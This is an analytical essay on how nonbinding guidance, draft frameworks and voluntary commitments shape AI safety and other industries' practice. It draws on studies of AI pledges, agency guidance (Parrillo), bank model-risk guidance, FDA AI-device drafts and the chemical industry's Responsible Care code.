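# How nonbinding guidance and draft frameworks shape AI safety practice before formal rules exist

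## What nonbinding guidance is and how its effects can be judged

Nonbinding guidance is a public document in which an authority says what it expects of firms, or how it reads the law, without creating a legal duty. Governments have long used it for pollution and public health, and they now rely on it for artificial intelligence, along with drafts, codes of practice and public promises by companies. Scholars often call all of these "soft law". Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, counted 634 such programmes for AI between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from the last three years of that period. Public bodies created 36% of them. Only about 30% of the 634 mentioned any means of enforcement or implementation.

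A company can ignore nonbinding guidance without breaking the law. People disagree about whether the guidance still changes how companies test, secure and release their models, and the evidence is harder to interpret than it seems.

### The instruments

A statute is a law made by a legislature, and everyone within its scope must obey it. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which is a company's policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

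Statutes often leave the details to an agency, whose rules also have the force of law. In the United States, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule against fake consumer reviews, which covers AI-generated reviews, is one such binding rule.

Guidance avoids most of that procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021), agencies can issue and revoke it faster, with fewer resources and less public involvement. In the European Union, the AI Act, a statute, defines a "general-purpose AI model" without naming any amount of computing power. The European Commission's nonbinding guidelines on the Act add an indicative figure of 10<sup>23</sup> operations of training compute. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia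 and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, found a developer on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, who mistook the figure for a threshold in the Act itself and concluded that the model was not general-purpose. American courts also struggle to distinguish law from guidance, which is one source of the legal objections to guidance.

A draft is a version that an authority can still change. Firms may act on it because it shows them what the authority is planning. On 4 August 2026, several technology companies went to Washington to review a draft White House framework for vetting the most capable models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that participation would be voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the text.

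A code of practice is a detailed text that companies may sign to show that they meet a more general legal duty. The EU published one for general-purpose AI in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as support for complying with the AI Act. Signing is optional, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

The last type is the voluntary commitment, a public promise by a company that carries no penalty of its own and is often negotiated with a government. In 2023 the White House obtained eight such commitments from 15 AI companies, including promises to attack their own models to find flaws ("red-teaming") and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Apple joined in 2024.

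It matters who writes the text, because a firm that helps set its own target can steer it towards what it already planned to do. In *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2007) distinguish promises an industry drafts for itself, programmes whose terms an agency sets, and agreements the two negotiate.

### Why governments choose them

Policymakers usually choose nonbinding guidance because it is faster than making formal rules. The White House (2023) presented its commitments as steps that companies could take immediately while the administration worked on regulation. Nonbinding guidance is also easier to revise because nobody has to defend it in court, which helps when the technology changes during drafting.

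Uncertainty is also a reason to use guidance before binding rules. If nobody yet knows which test best predicts that a model is dangerous, a rule may require the wrong one. Morgenstern and colleagues note that voluntary programmes let an agency gain experience with a new problem and a new industry, and let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal.

An American agency can make binding rules only where Congress has given it the power, so nonbinding guidance is sometimes its only option. Morgenstern and colleagues observe that most voluntary environmental programmes deal with pollutants that the law does not yet cover and for which legal authority may be hard to get. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 28 voluntary programmes in 1996 and 87 in 2005.

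Political deadlock can also prolong reliance on voluntary commitments. When the first seven companies made theirs in July 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported that the commitments were a stopgap ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress. The companies promised to keep them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. In September 2026, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, was still describing dozens of bills in both chambers. The same day, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI firms, but this too was still a draft. Voluntary commitments may even contribute to the delay, since one reason firms join voluntary programmes is to prevent or delay mandatory ones.

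### Three hypotheses

The optimistic hypothesis is that guidance leads firms to do safety work they would not otherwise have done. If this is right, firms should put more models through serious tests, give outside testers more time, and delay some releases because of what the tests found, compared with what they did before the document appeared or would have done without it. The change should also be larger at firms that the document reaches than at similar firms that it doesn't reach.

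A second hypothesis is that these documents entrench early incumbents. Writing a long safety framework and hiring staff to answer official questions takes a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of a large company's. Firms that take part in the drafting can also steer the text towards their existing practices. If so, smaller firms and later entrants should spend more for their size, have less influence over the wording, and do worse on any scorecard based on it.

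Some evidence is consistent with entrenchment but doesn't establish it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text of the commitments. The seven that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. The first group may have scored higher because it had more time to publish documents, although both groups had over 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect instead that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Those firms may have shaped the text, or the government may just have first invited the firms that cared most about safety.

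The third hypothesis is box-checking, which researchers call symbolic compliance. If it is right, policies, job titles and reports should multiply without matching changes in tests, security or release decisions. On Hugging Face, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 1,394 repository descriptions that mention the AI Act, out of more than four million. Of these, 1,129 were statements about compliance or responsibility. They were often only a sentence or two long and dealt more with who is responsible than with how anyone complies. However, a project with a thin statement can still have done solid work. The AI Act is also binding law, so the suspicion of box-checking is not limited to voluntary texts.

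All three hypotheses can hold at once. After the same pledge, a large developer might start running a new test, a mid-sized rival might copy the policy without testing anything, and a start-up might pay lawyers with money meant for engineers. An average over the three companies would show a modest improvement but not these differences.

### Why counting signatories fails

The number of signatories who now do what they promised is, on its own, almost no evidence of what a pledge achieved. Economists encountered this problem long ago when studying pollution. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that poor data, doubtful credibility and self-selection have led people to overstate what voluntary programmes achieve.

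Self-selection means that the firms most willing to sign are often the ones already doing the work. The EPA's 33/50 programme shows how much this can matter. In 1991 the agency began inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Releases fell on schedule and then ahead of it. However, *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that about 40% of the reductions up to 1992 came before the programme started and about 26% came from companies that never joined. These shares may overlap, so they should not be added. Releases of chemicals outside the programme had also fallen substantially, which suggests that something other than the pledge was reducing releases.

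Public disclosures also don't reliably show what companies do. Wang and colleagues scored only what companies had made public, so a zero meant that they had found insufficient evidence, and a company may protect its model weights very well without saying so. Scores can also be too high. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they built no models that produce either. Companies' promises can also change. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks and found that, in their own accounts, developers failed to identify 64% of the material changes, on a strict count. Someone who checks a company against its current framework may therefore be using an easier promise than the original.

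Pollution researchers could avoid this problem because American law required facilities to report their toxic releases whether or not they had joined a voluntary programme. AI has no such register. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no standardised external audits of safety frameworks exist, and lists whether voluntary commitments are being fulfilled among the gaps in evidence.

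Even when conduct clearly changes, something other than the guidance document may be the cause. An incident may frighten a company into testing more. Customers may demand a security review, or a competitor may publish one. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' sample reported what their models can do, which is also good marketing. A firm may also change its conduct now because it expects a rule or an enforcement action later, which is called anticipatory compliance. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote the owners of two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, who withdrew them partly to get ahead of AI Act requirements due in 2026. But the owners also said they were tidying up their range of models, and even they might not be able to say how much each reason mattered.

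### What a good test needs

A convincing test of guidance's effects needs a baseline, a comparison group and a measure of conduct. In a hypothetical case, twenty companies sign a pledge to test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and twenty others do not. Inspectors with access to the companies' records check which ones actually test their models this way.

| | Ran the test before the pledge | Ran it a year after | Change |
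|---|---|---|---|
| 20 signatories | 14 (70%) | 16 (80%) | +10 points |
| 20 non-signatories | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) | +10 points |

A press release could truthfully announce that 80% of signatories run the test, or that signatories are twice as likely to run it as everyone else. Neither figure measures the pledge. The baseline shows that 70% were testing already, which leaves at most 10 points to explain. The comparison group rose by 10 points without signing anything. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

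(80 − 70) − (40 − 30) = 0

Economists call this a difference-in-differences, and here it gives the pledge no credit at all.

The estimate of zero assumes that without the pledge, testing would have risen by the same amount in both groups. That could be wrong. The two non-signatories that began testing may have done so because of the pledge, either to keep up with rivals or because they expected the government to call on them next. In that case the pledge affected both groups, and subtracting one group's increase from the other's removes its effect. The signatories also had less room to improve. Two of the six signatories that weren't yet testing began to, which is a third, compared with two of fourteen, or a seventh, among the non-signatories. By that measure, the pledge may have helped. Only two companies in each group began testing, too few to support much confidence in either interpretation.

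In real studies, too, the choice of comparison group can change the answer. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, re-examined the 33/50 programme using 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Some facilities had made their own commitment and others had not. Emissions fell, but committing was not associated with the fall. Xiang Bi and Madhu Khanna also compared facilities, but included those whose parent companies had stayed out. They found that participants cut releases significantly faster, though the strength of the effect varied. Morgenstern and colleagues used confidential census data to compare participants in two climate programmes with similar non-participants, and estimated the effect on fuel and electricity spending at no more than 10% and probably under 5%. Matisoff (2015), in *Sources of specification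 errors in the assessment of voluntary environmental programs*, argues that the standard models may hide the effects of such programmes by controlling for the mechanisms through which they work. A small estimate therefore doesn't prove that the effect was small, but anyone who claims a large effect still has to provide evidence for it.

There may be no comparison group for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Commerce Department access to their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that every major American frontier lab now takes part. A researcher can still compare a company with its own past, early signatories with late ones, or American developers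 with foreign ones, but each of these comparisons is a weaker test than one with a similar company that stayed out.

When the effect of a guidance document can't be tested cleanly, it still helps to know what happens to a firm that ignores it, who can see whether the firm complies, what changed in practice, and who wrote it. Who can see compliance often determines how much anyone can learn about what changed. If only the company can see its own conduct, outsiders can't tell a real improvement from a well-written policy.

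## Why firms follow agency guidance they are free to ignore

Drug companies in the United States routinely plan studies costing tens of millions of dollars around guidance that has no legal force, while many construction companies barely look at the government's guidance on workplace safety. Both are free to ignore the guidance, so its legal status can't explain the difference.

The most detailed explanation comes from the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). Earlier scholars had mostly studied court cases, although few guidance documents reach a court. In an influential 1992 article, Robert Anthony argued that agencies often use guidance deliberately to coerce firms without following the procedure for binding rules. Parrillo agrees that firms often have no practical choice about following guidance, but he attributes most of the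 pressure to how Congress designed the regulatory system and little of it to bad faith among officials.

### How Parrillo studied guidance

Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes and without a fixed list of questions. He began with well-connected people at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure and commissioned the study. He asked them who knew about guidance from experience, interviewed those people, and asked them for more names. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation. He followed the chain of names furthest for the EPA and for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices.

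About 48% of the interviewees worked in industry, 26% in agencies, 19% in unions and other non-governmental organisations, and 7% elsewhere. Fifty-eight of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies had once worked for one.

Open-ended interviews work well when a researcher doesn't yet know what to ask. Edward Rubin noted in a 2022 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, that they can't show how common a practice is. He still finds it convincing when several people with decades of experience agree that something is widespread.

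The sample is also unlikely to include small manufacturers that have never heard of a guidance document, because experts on guidance recommend other experts. The study has no baseline, so the interviews are much better evidence of why firms comply than of how much guidance changes what they do.

### What pushes firms to comply

Firms are under the most pressure to follow guidance when they need the agency's permission. No company can sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and a rejected study may have cost $100 million. A former senior FDA official told Parrillo that applicants should find out what the agency wants and then "do it and don't argue". The pressure grows with the value of the approval, the uncertainty about how to get it, the cost of applying again, and the agency's freedom to delay.

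An agency's power to delay an approval can matter as much as its power to refuse one. Carmakers need the EPA to certify a new model's emissions before they can ship it, and a delay of a year or two is enough for a competitor to get ahead. A paper mill has to renew its emissions permit every five years, but if it applies on time, the old permit stays valid until the EPA decides. According to a former senior EPA official, the mills can push back against the agency in ways that carmakers won't risk.

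Pesticides provide an even cleaner comparison because the company, the product and the agency stay the same, and the main change is that the company no longer needs permission once the product is registered. Before the EPA registers a new pesticide, the manufacturer runs whatever studies the agency's guidance recommends. Afterward, the EPA can cancel the registration only through a long proceeding, and an EPA official said that manufacturers can then decline what the agency asks for.

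Firms also follow guidance to stay on good terms with an agency that watches them continuously. Bank examiners may spend weeks inside a bank, reading any document and interviewing any employee they choose. A bad report can hold up a merger or a new branch. Banking law is so complicated that every bank will eventually break some rule, and when that happens the bank wants the examiner to treat it as an honest mistake. A former senior Federal Reserve official therefore advised banks never to tell an examiner that something "was only guidance". In one case an examiner supported a criticism by citing his own article in the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this was improper, but the bank chose not to argue.

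A firm may risk good relations with its regulator if enough money is at stake. A former consumer-finance consultant guessed that a bank wouldn't antagonise its regulator over a business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might over one worth $100 million. Many services for poor customers are worth the smaller amounts, so guidance meant to reduce banks' risks can stop them from offering these services.

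It is less clear that agencies punish firms for being difficult. Several people who dealt with the FDA thought companies exaggerated the danger, since reviewers base their decisions on the data. Daniel Troy, then general counsel of GlaxoSmithKline, thought deliberate retaliation was rare but that an official a company had overruled might be less generous next time. Fear of retaliation may be enough to make firms comply, even if it rarely happens.

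A company's response also depends on which employees handle the guidance. Drug and device makers have regulatory affairs departments that deal with the FDA, and banks and hospitals employ compliance officers. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have encouraged firms to build compliance programmes, and some large firms have hired hundreds or thousands of people for them. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer who advised companies at Sidley Austin, said that regulatory affairs staff see disagreement with the agency as failure, while lawyers regard argument as normal. The general counsel of a large company could not remember anyone asking whether the company could skip a piece of guidance. But Parrillo warns that there is little public data on how much authority compliance officers have.

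The last incentive is the risk of later punishment. Its strength depends on the chance that the agency notices, the cost of going through a case, the chance of losing it, and the size of the sanction. The threat is real in health care, where the government excludes about 3,000 to 4,000 people and firms a year from programmes such as Medicare, and several excluded hospitals closed quickly. In other industries, even large fines may be small compared with the revenue from the product concerned.

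Bad publicity also deters some firms more than others. Studies of share prices find that when a company harms its own customers or investors, its value falls by more than the expected penalties and damages. In cases of accounting fraud, it falls by about seven times more than those costs. The studies find no extra loss when the victims are third parties, as with most pollution.

### Where guidance has little force

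The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has almost none of this leverage. Employers don't need its approval. It has so few inspectors that, in the states it inspects, it could visit each employer about once a century. Fines are often $3,000 to $5,000, and there had been only about twelve criminal convictions since 1970. John Newquist, who worked at OSHA for 29 years, said the average construction company or manufacturer followed its guidance "not at all". Others told Parrillo that nobody knew how many employers complied.

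Large companies pay attention to OSHA guidance, and a former deputy head of the agency said it had a profound influence on his Fortune 100 clients. But these companies' safety specialists often know more than OSHA, so they may be more willing than a bank's compliance staff to question its guidance. Firms with fewer than 500 to 1,000 employees rarely have a full-time safety officer.

The Federal Trade Commission has a similar problem in consumer protection. David Vladeck, who used to run that part of the agency, described its campaign against companies that cheated people in debt. The agency sued about 25 of them but had to prove each case separately, and many other scams continued until it made a binding rule.

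Guidance didn't change reputable companies much either. Vladeck said that the Commission could usually win only against firms that fell below the accepted standards of their industry, so guidance couldn't raise those standards. The one exception he knew of, the 2009 guidance on product endorsements in social media, restored an old norm. If he is right, the Commission's guidance could bring a careless AI company up to common practice but could not make the industry adopt a safety test that no company yet runs.

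The same guidance document can have more force in one setting than in another. Guidance on the Clean Water Act, a pollution statute, describes which land the Act covers. If a landowner asks the Army Corps of Engineers for a decision before building, the guidance may work much like a binding rule. If an owner builds without asking, the EPA has to find the site and prove that the Act applies, and the guidance is little help in court.

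### The incentives as an inequality

Parrillo's incentives can be turned into a simple calculation, which one drug company executive already partly makes. She said her company considers the probability of enforcement "times" the damage to the business. With delay and goodwill added, a firm that cares only about money should follow guidance when

C < d(K + vS) + D + G

C is the extra cost of following the guidance, compared with what the firm would otherwise do. If the firm doesn't follow it, d is the chance that the agency notices and opens a case, K is the cost of the case whatever its result, v is the chance that the firm loses, and S is the sanction. D is the expected cost of a delayed or refused approval, and G is the expected cost of lost goodwill.

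In an example with invented figures, two firms would each have to spend $2 million to follow a guidance document on software testing. A firm that departs from the document has a 5% chance of facing a case that costs $1 million to fight and has a 50% chance of ending in a $4 million sanction. Its expected enforcement cost is therefore 0.05 × (1 + 0.5 × 4), or $0.15 million. One of the firms also needs approval for its product. If that firm departs from the guidance, it also faces a 30% chance of a six-month delay at $1.5 million a month, which adds an expected $2.7 million, and it expects to lose $0.4 million in goodwill.

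| Invented figures, in $ million | Firm that needs approval | Firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of following the guidance | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Expected cost of enforcement | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Expected cost of delay | 2.70 | 0 |
| Expected cost of lost goodwill | 0.40 | 0 |
| Total expected cost of departing | 3.25 | 0.15 |
| Cheaper choice | Follow | Ignore |

The firm that needs approval would follow the guidance even if the agency never punished anyone. If it could sell its product while waiting, as the paper mill can keep running, delay would cost it nothing and it would have less reason to follow the guidance.

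To persuade the other firm to follow the guidance, the chance of an enforcement case would have to rise from 5% to more than two-thirds, or the sanction from $4 million to more than $78 million. An AI developer that can release a model without a licence is in much the same position, unless it expects to need something else from the government.

The cost of compliance also helps explain which firms choose to follow guidance. A firm that already runs the recommended tests can comply at almost no extra cost, so it will do so even under very weak pressure.

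### Values and the people who make the decision

Ming Hsu Chen, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks this kind of reasoning misses some of the motives for compliance. In *A “Worm’s Eye” View of the Practical Effect of Guidance*, she argues that firms may cooperate because they trust an agency or share its aims. She points to schools that thoroughly follow federal guidance on language and sexual harassment, although the office that issues it doesn't sue to enforce it. She also cites environmental firms that do more than guidance recommends, partly for their reputation.

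These cases show that weak enforcement doesn't always mean weak compliance, but values explain them less clearly than Chen suggests. Reputation is worth money, and a school that depends on federal funds has reason to keep the government happy. Chen also places the FDA among the agencies with weaker incentives, which is the opposite of what Parrillo found. Her objection to his sample is stronger, because his main examples come from industries where money and self-interest are prominent, so his interviews may have missed organisations that comply for other reasons.

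In *Agency Guidance and the Agency Costs of Compliance*, Sean Griffith of Fordham Law School accepts that self-interest matters but argues that compliance officers don't simply serve a company's shareholders. Prosecutors pushed companies to create compliance departments, and the officers may gain influence inside the firm when more guidance documents seem mandatory. They may also sincerely believe that asking for exceptions weakens compliance. Outside consultants can sell more advice if the requirements look complicated and binding.

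The company bears the cost of following guidance (C in the inequality), while the compliance officer takes much of the blame if an examiner is unhappy. The officer may therefore follow guidance even when the company would save money by departing from it. This makes guidance more powerful but also makes box-checking more likely. An officer whose main aim is to satisfy the examiner may care more about a complete file than about whether the recommended test finds anything.

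### Why agencies rarely make exceptions

An agency could reduce the pressure to follow guidance by letting firms depart from it when they have a good reason. Officials are supposed to consider requests to do so, but Parrillo found that they often refuse even those they see merit in.

Much of the pressure on an agency to refuse exceptions comes from other companies. A firm that has paid to follow guidance will object if its competitor gets an exception. Adam Kushner, formerly the EPA's head of civil enforcement, told companies that they might find the agency's penalty policy arbitrary, but at least it was equally arbitrary for everyone. Journalists, campaigners and members of Congress may also suspect favouritism. Once one firm gets an exception, others will ask for the same.

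Considering a request to depart from guidance also takes time. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes circulars that describe one way to meet a safety rule. An airline that prefers another way must in effect redo the agency's research, and officials must then check the result. The Army Corps of Engineers makes about 45,000 decisions a year on whether land falls under the Clean Water Act, so its staff work from a checklist. Exceptions usually need approval from a senior official, who has even less time. Many firms don't appeal to senior officials because the reviewer whose decision they would be challenging may handle their next application.

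Some officials refuse alternatives because they are convinced the guidance is right. Parrillo finds this the most troubling reason, since an agency that wants to rule out other approaches on principle should go through the procedure for a binding rule.

His remedy is "principled flexibility", under which an agency would explain each exception publicly in writing and give the same exception to later firms in the same situation. Competitors would then have less reason to suspect favouritism, and the agency could limit an exception by stating what was unusual about the case. The aviation agency already does something similar with new technology. It negotiates the first exceptions privately to protect trade secrets and later publishes a general policy that other companies can use.

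The drawback is that officials have to investigate and explain each decision, and the first company to argue for an exception pays for evidence that its competitors can use for free. Parrillo therefore wants agencies to focus on the documents that put the most pressure on firms and for which consistency matters least.

Griffith doubts that this would be enough, because a compliance officer may never ask for the exception. He would put compliance departments under the company's general counsel, who understands that guidance isn't binding and would seek an exception whenever following it cost the company more than it was worth. That might produce better decisions for shareholders, but the cheapest choice for them may be bad for everyone else when a safety failure would mostly hurt people outside the company.

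### Bank guidance on models

Banks use mathematical models to approve loans, detect fraud and estimate losses, and a bad model can cost them a lot of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on this risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The agencies said banks should keep track of their models, test them before and during use, and compare their predictions with what happened. They also said models should face "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who know enough to find the flaws and have enough authority to get them fixed.

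SR 11-7 created no legal duty, but the examiners who read it could inspect a bank's models and internal records. Parrillo's interviewees discussed bank guidance in general, but their account suggests why a bank would hesitate to tell an examiner that testing a model was optional. Outsiders can see much less, because supervisory ratings are confidential and a bank's published policy on models doesn't show whether its staff ever stopped a bad model.

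SR 11-7 may have influenced firms other than banks. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor with an interest in making such guidance sound important, financial technology companies, insurers and asset managers also based their policies on it because they had nothing more concrete. If that is right, fear of bank examiners can't fully explain the document's influence. These firms may simply have found it easier to copy an existing standard than to write their own.

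In 2018 the banking agencies stated that guidance was not binding. Banks' trade groups wanted firmer limits on how examiners used it, so they petitioned the agencies to make that statement a rule, and the agencies agreed. Under the Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the Federal Reserve may not take enforcement action on that basis. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of sound practice.

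Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans but never checks whether the borrowers repay. An examiner can write that relying on an unchecked model endangers the bank's finances, and then point to SR 11-7 for a better approach, but can't write that the bank violated the guidance. One commenter on the proposed rule thought this distinction would be difficult for "human beings to parse in practice", but the Federal Reserve considered it clear.

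The trade groups also wanted examiners to issue formal criticisms only when a bank had broken the law. The Federal Reserve refused because it wants examiners to catch bad practices before they become violations. It also refused to treat the examples in guidance as a safe harbour, a legal protection for firms that follow a named standard, so a bank can follow the guidance and still receive criticism.

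The 2021 rule removed any sanction merely for departing from guidance, but banks still needed permission to expand and the trust of their examiners. Two public interest groups nevertheless opposed the rule, and one argued that banks would take it as a sign that they had more freedom to ignore guidance. Without access to examination reports from before and after the rule, it is hard to know whether they did.

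On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk management. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) calls the new guidance more "principles-based", meaning that it relies more on general aims and less on prescribed steps. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier threshold was $1 billion, according to RiskTemplate, so many smaller banks may now feel less pressure to build an elaborate system.

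The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. It applies to other AI models, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The guidance can therefore cover a machine-learning system that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that answers customers' questions about loans. Leung (2026) reported in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* that the agencies planned to ask the public separately for information about the risks of AI models.

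Banks shouldn't take the exclusion as permission to stop testing chatbots. In 2021 the Federal Reserve noted that it can use its legal powers whether or not it has issued guidance on a subject. An examiner could still criticise a bank for a dangerous chatbot, but the bank would have less warning of what the examiner expected. Parrillo told a House committee in *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018) that deciding case by case is usually less transparent than issuing guidance, and that most firms probably want guidance for this reason.

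### FDA draft guidance on AI medical devices

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for companies that make medical devices containing AI, and invited comments on it. The guidance covers how to manage a device after release and what to include in an application, such as how the company trained and tested the model. The draft may change, and even final FDA guidance leaves a company free to propose another approach.

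Applicants often follow draft guidance before it is final. A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking approval almost always follow drafts, because a draft is the best available evidence of the agency's current thinking. Richard Naples, then chief regulatory officer of the device maker Becton Dickinson, also generally followed drafts, although he sometimes asked for exceptions. He recommended challenging only a specific part of a document, using scientific evidence and without bringing lawyers.

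A company that ignores a draft can still succeed, and it can ask the FDA in advance whether another method would be acceptable. But a former FDA official said the agency often replies that the company may try it and that reviewers will decide later, after the company has paid for the study. A start-up with money for only one study may be unable to take that risk. For such a company, a draft can have nearly the same effect as a rule, and when the FDA finalizes the draft matters less than when the company applies.

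These interviews took place years before the 2025 draft, so they can only suggest how AI companies would respond to it. A researcher could test the prediction by comparing applications for AI devices before and after January 2025, using applications for other medical software as a control group. Even a clear change would not show that the draft created a new demand, because FDA staff also explain their expectations in private meetings and may have asked for the same information before the draft made the request public.

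Reviewers see a company's full application, while the public sees much less. Longer public summaries of AI devices after the draft could therefore mean that companies tested their models on more patients, or only that they described the same tests in more detail.

The FDA's leverage is also weaker once a device is on the market. Officials at Public Citizen, a group that monitors the agency, told Parrillo that compliance becomes a serious problem after approval. This is a particular concern for AI, because a model that worked well in testing may do worse in a hospital with different patients or equipment. A large manufacturer that expects to submit more devices still has a reason to monitor its product as the FDA recommends, but a start-up with a single approved device has much less to lose if it stops monitoring.

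## The chemical industry's voluntary code and its effect on pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, followed. Chemical companies uninvolved in either leak also lost the public's trust. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) cites industry figures showing that favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another.

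The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code named Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the association wanted to improve the industry's image and expected stricter regulation. Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, observed that trade associations impose them only in industries the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe.

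### What members promised

Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but didn't limit how much companies could pollute. For example, one required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

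Chemical executives sat on the association's board. Each company graded its own progress every year in a report signed by its chief executive, and no outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it never expelled any. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, because it limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on each other.

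The American nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had more power behind it. It twice gave the government's nuclear regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

A code without penalties might still reduce pollution. Chief executives may be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, managers may come to care more about pollution, and companies can learn from each other how to reduce waste more cheaply. But King and Lenox also describe how a code could make things worse. If membership makes careful and careless companies look alike, a careless one can join to escape scrutiny and then put in less effort. After an accident, it can say that it followed accepted practice.

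### Pollution and accidents

To find out which happened, King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, the public register to which American factories must report their toxic releases. The register began in 1987, before the code existed. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, with data up to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

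A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity:

E = Σ w<sub>c</sub>e<sub>c</sub>

Here e<sub>c</sub> is the number of pounds of chemical c that the facility released, and the chemical's weight, w<sub>c</sub>, is one divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that requires emergency action. A highly toxic chemical such as arsenic, with a limit of one pound, has a weight of 1, while isopropyl alcohol, with a limit of 5,000 pounds, has a weight of 0.0002. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and type of production, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

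Members were dirtier than similar firms when the code began, and in the simplest comparison they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own past, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But this method can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the code slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster.

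The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to their old pace. Non-members may have sped up because the code made campaigners and customers pay more attention to them. If so, the code did some good that comparing members with non-members would miss. Lenox attributed most of the industry's progress to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

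In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised the earlier study for not dealing properly with self-selection. In their raw figures, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. The code may not explain this difference, because members may have had more easy cuts left to make, and federal law was forcing many plants to cut hazardous air pollutants anyway.

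Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed to separate the code's effect from the effect of the type of company that joined. They used the circumstances of a company's other plants, which could make it more likely to join without directly changing pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up its plant there, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana comes under the code too, even though nobody in Louisiana has pressed for a cleanup.

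With this method, the apparent advantage of members disappeared. In an early version of the analysis, members' plants didn't reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants, and some calculations showed an increase of 7–9%. In the final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress.

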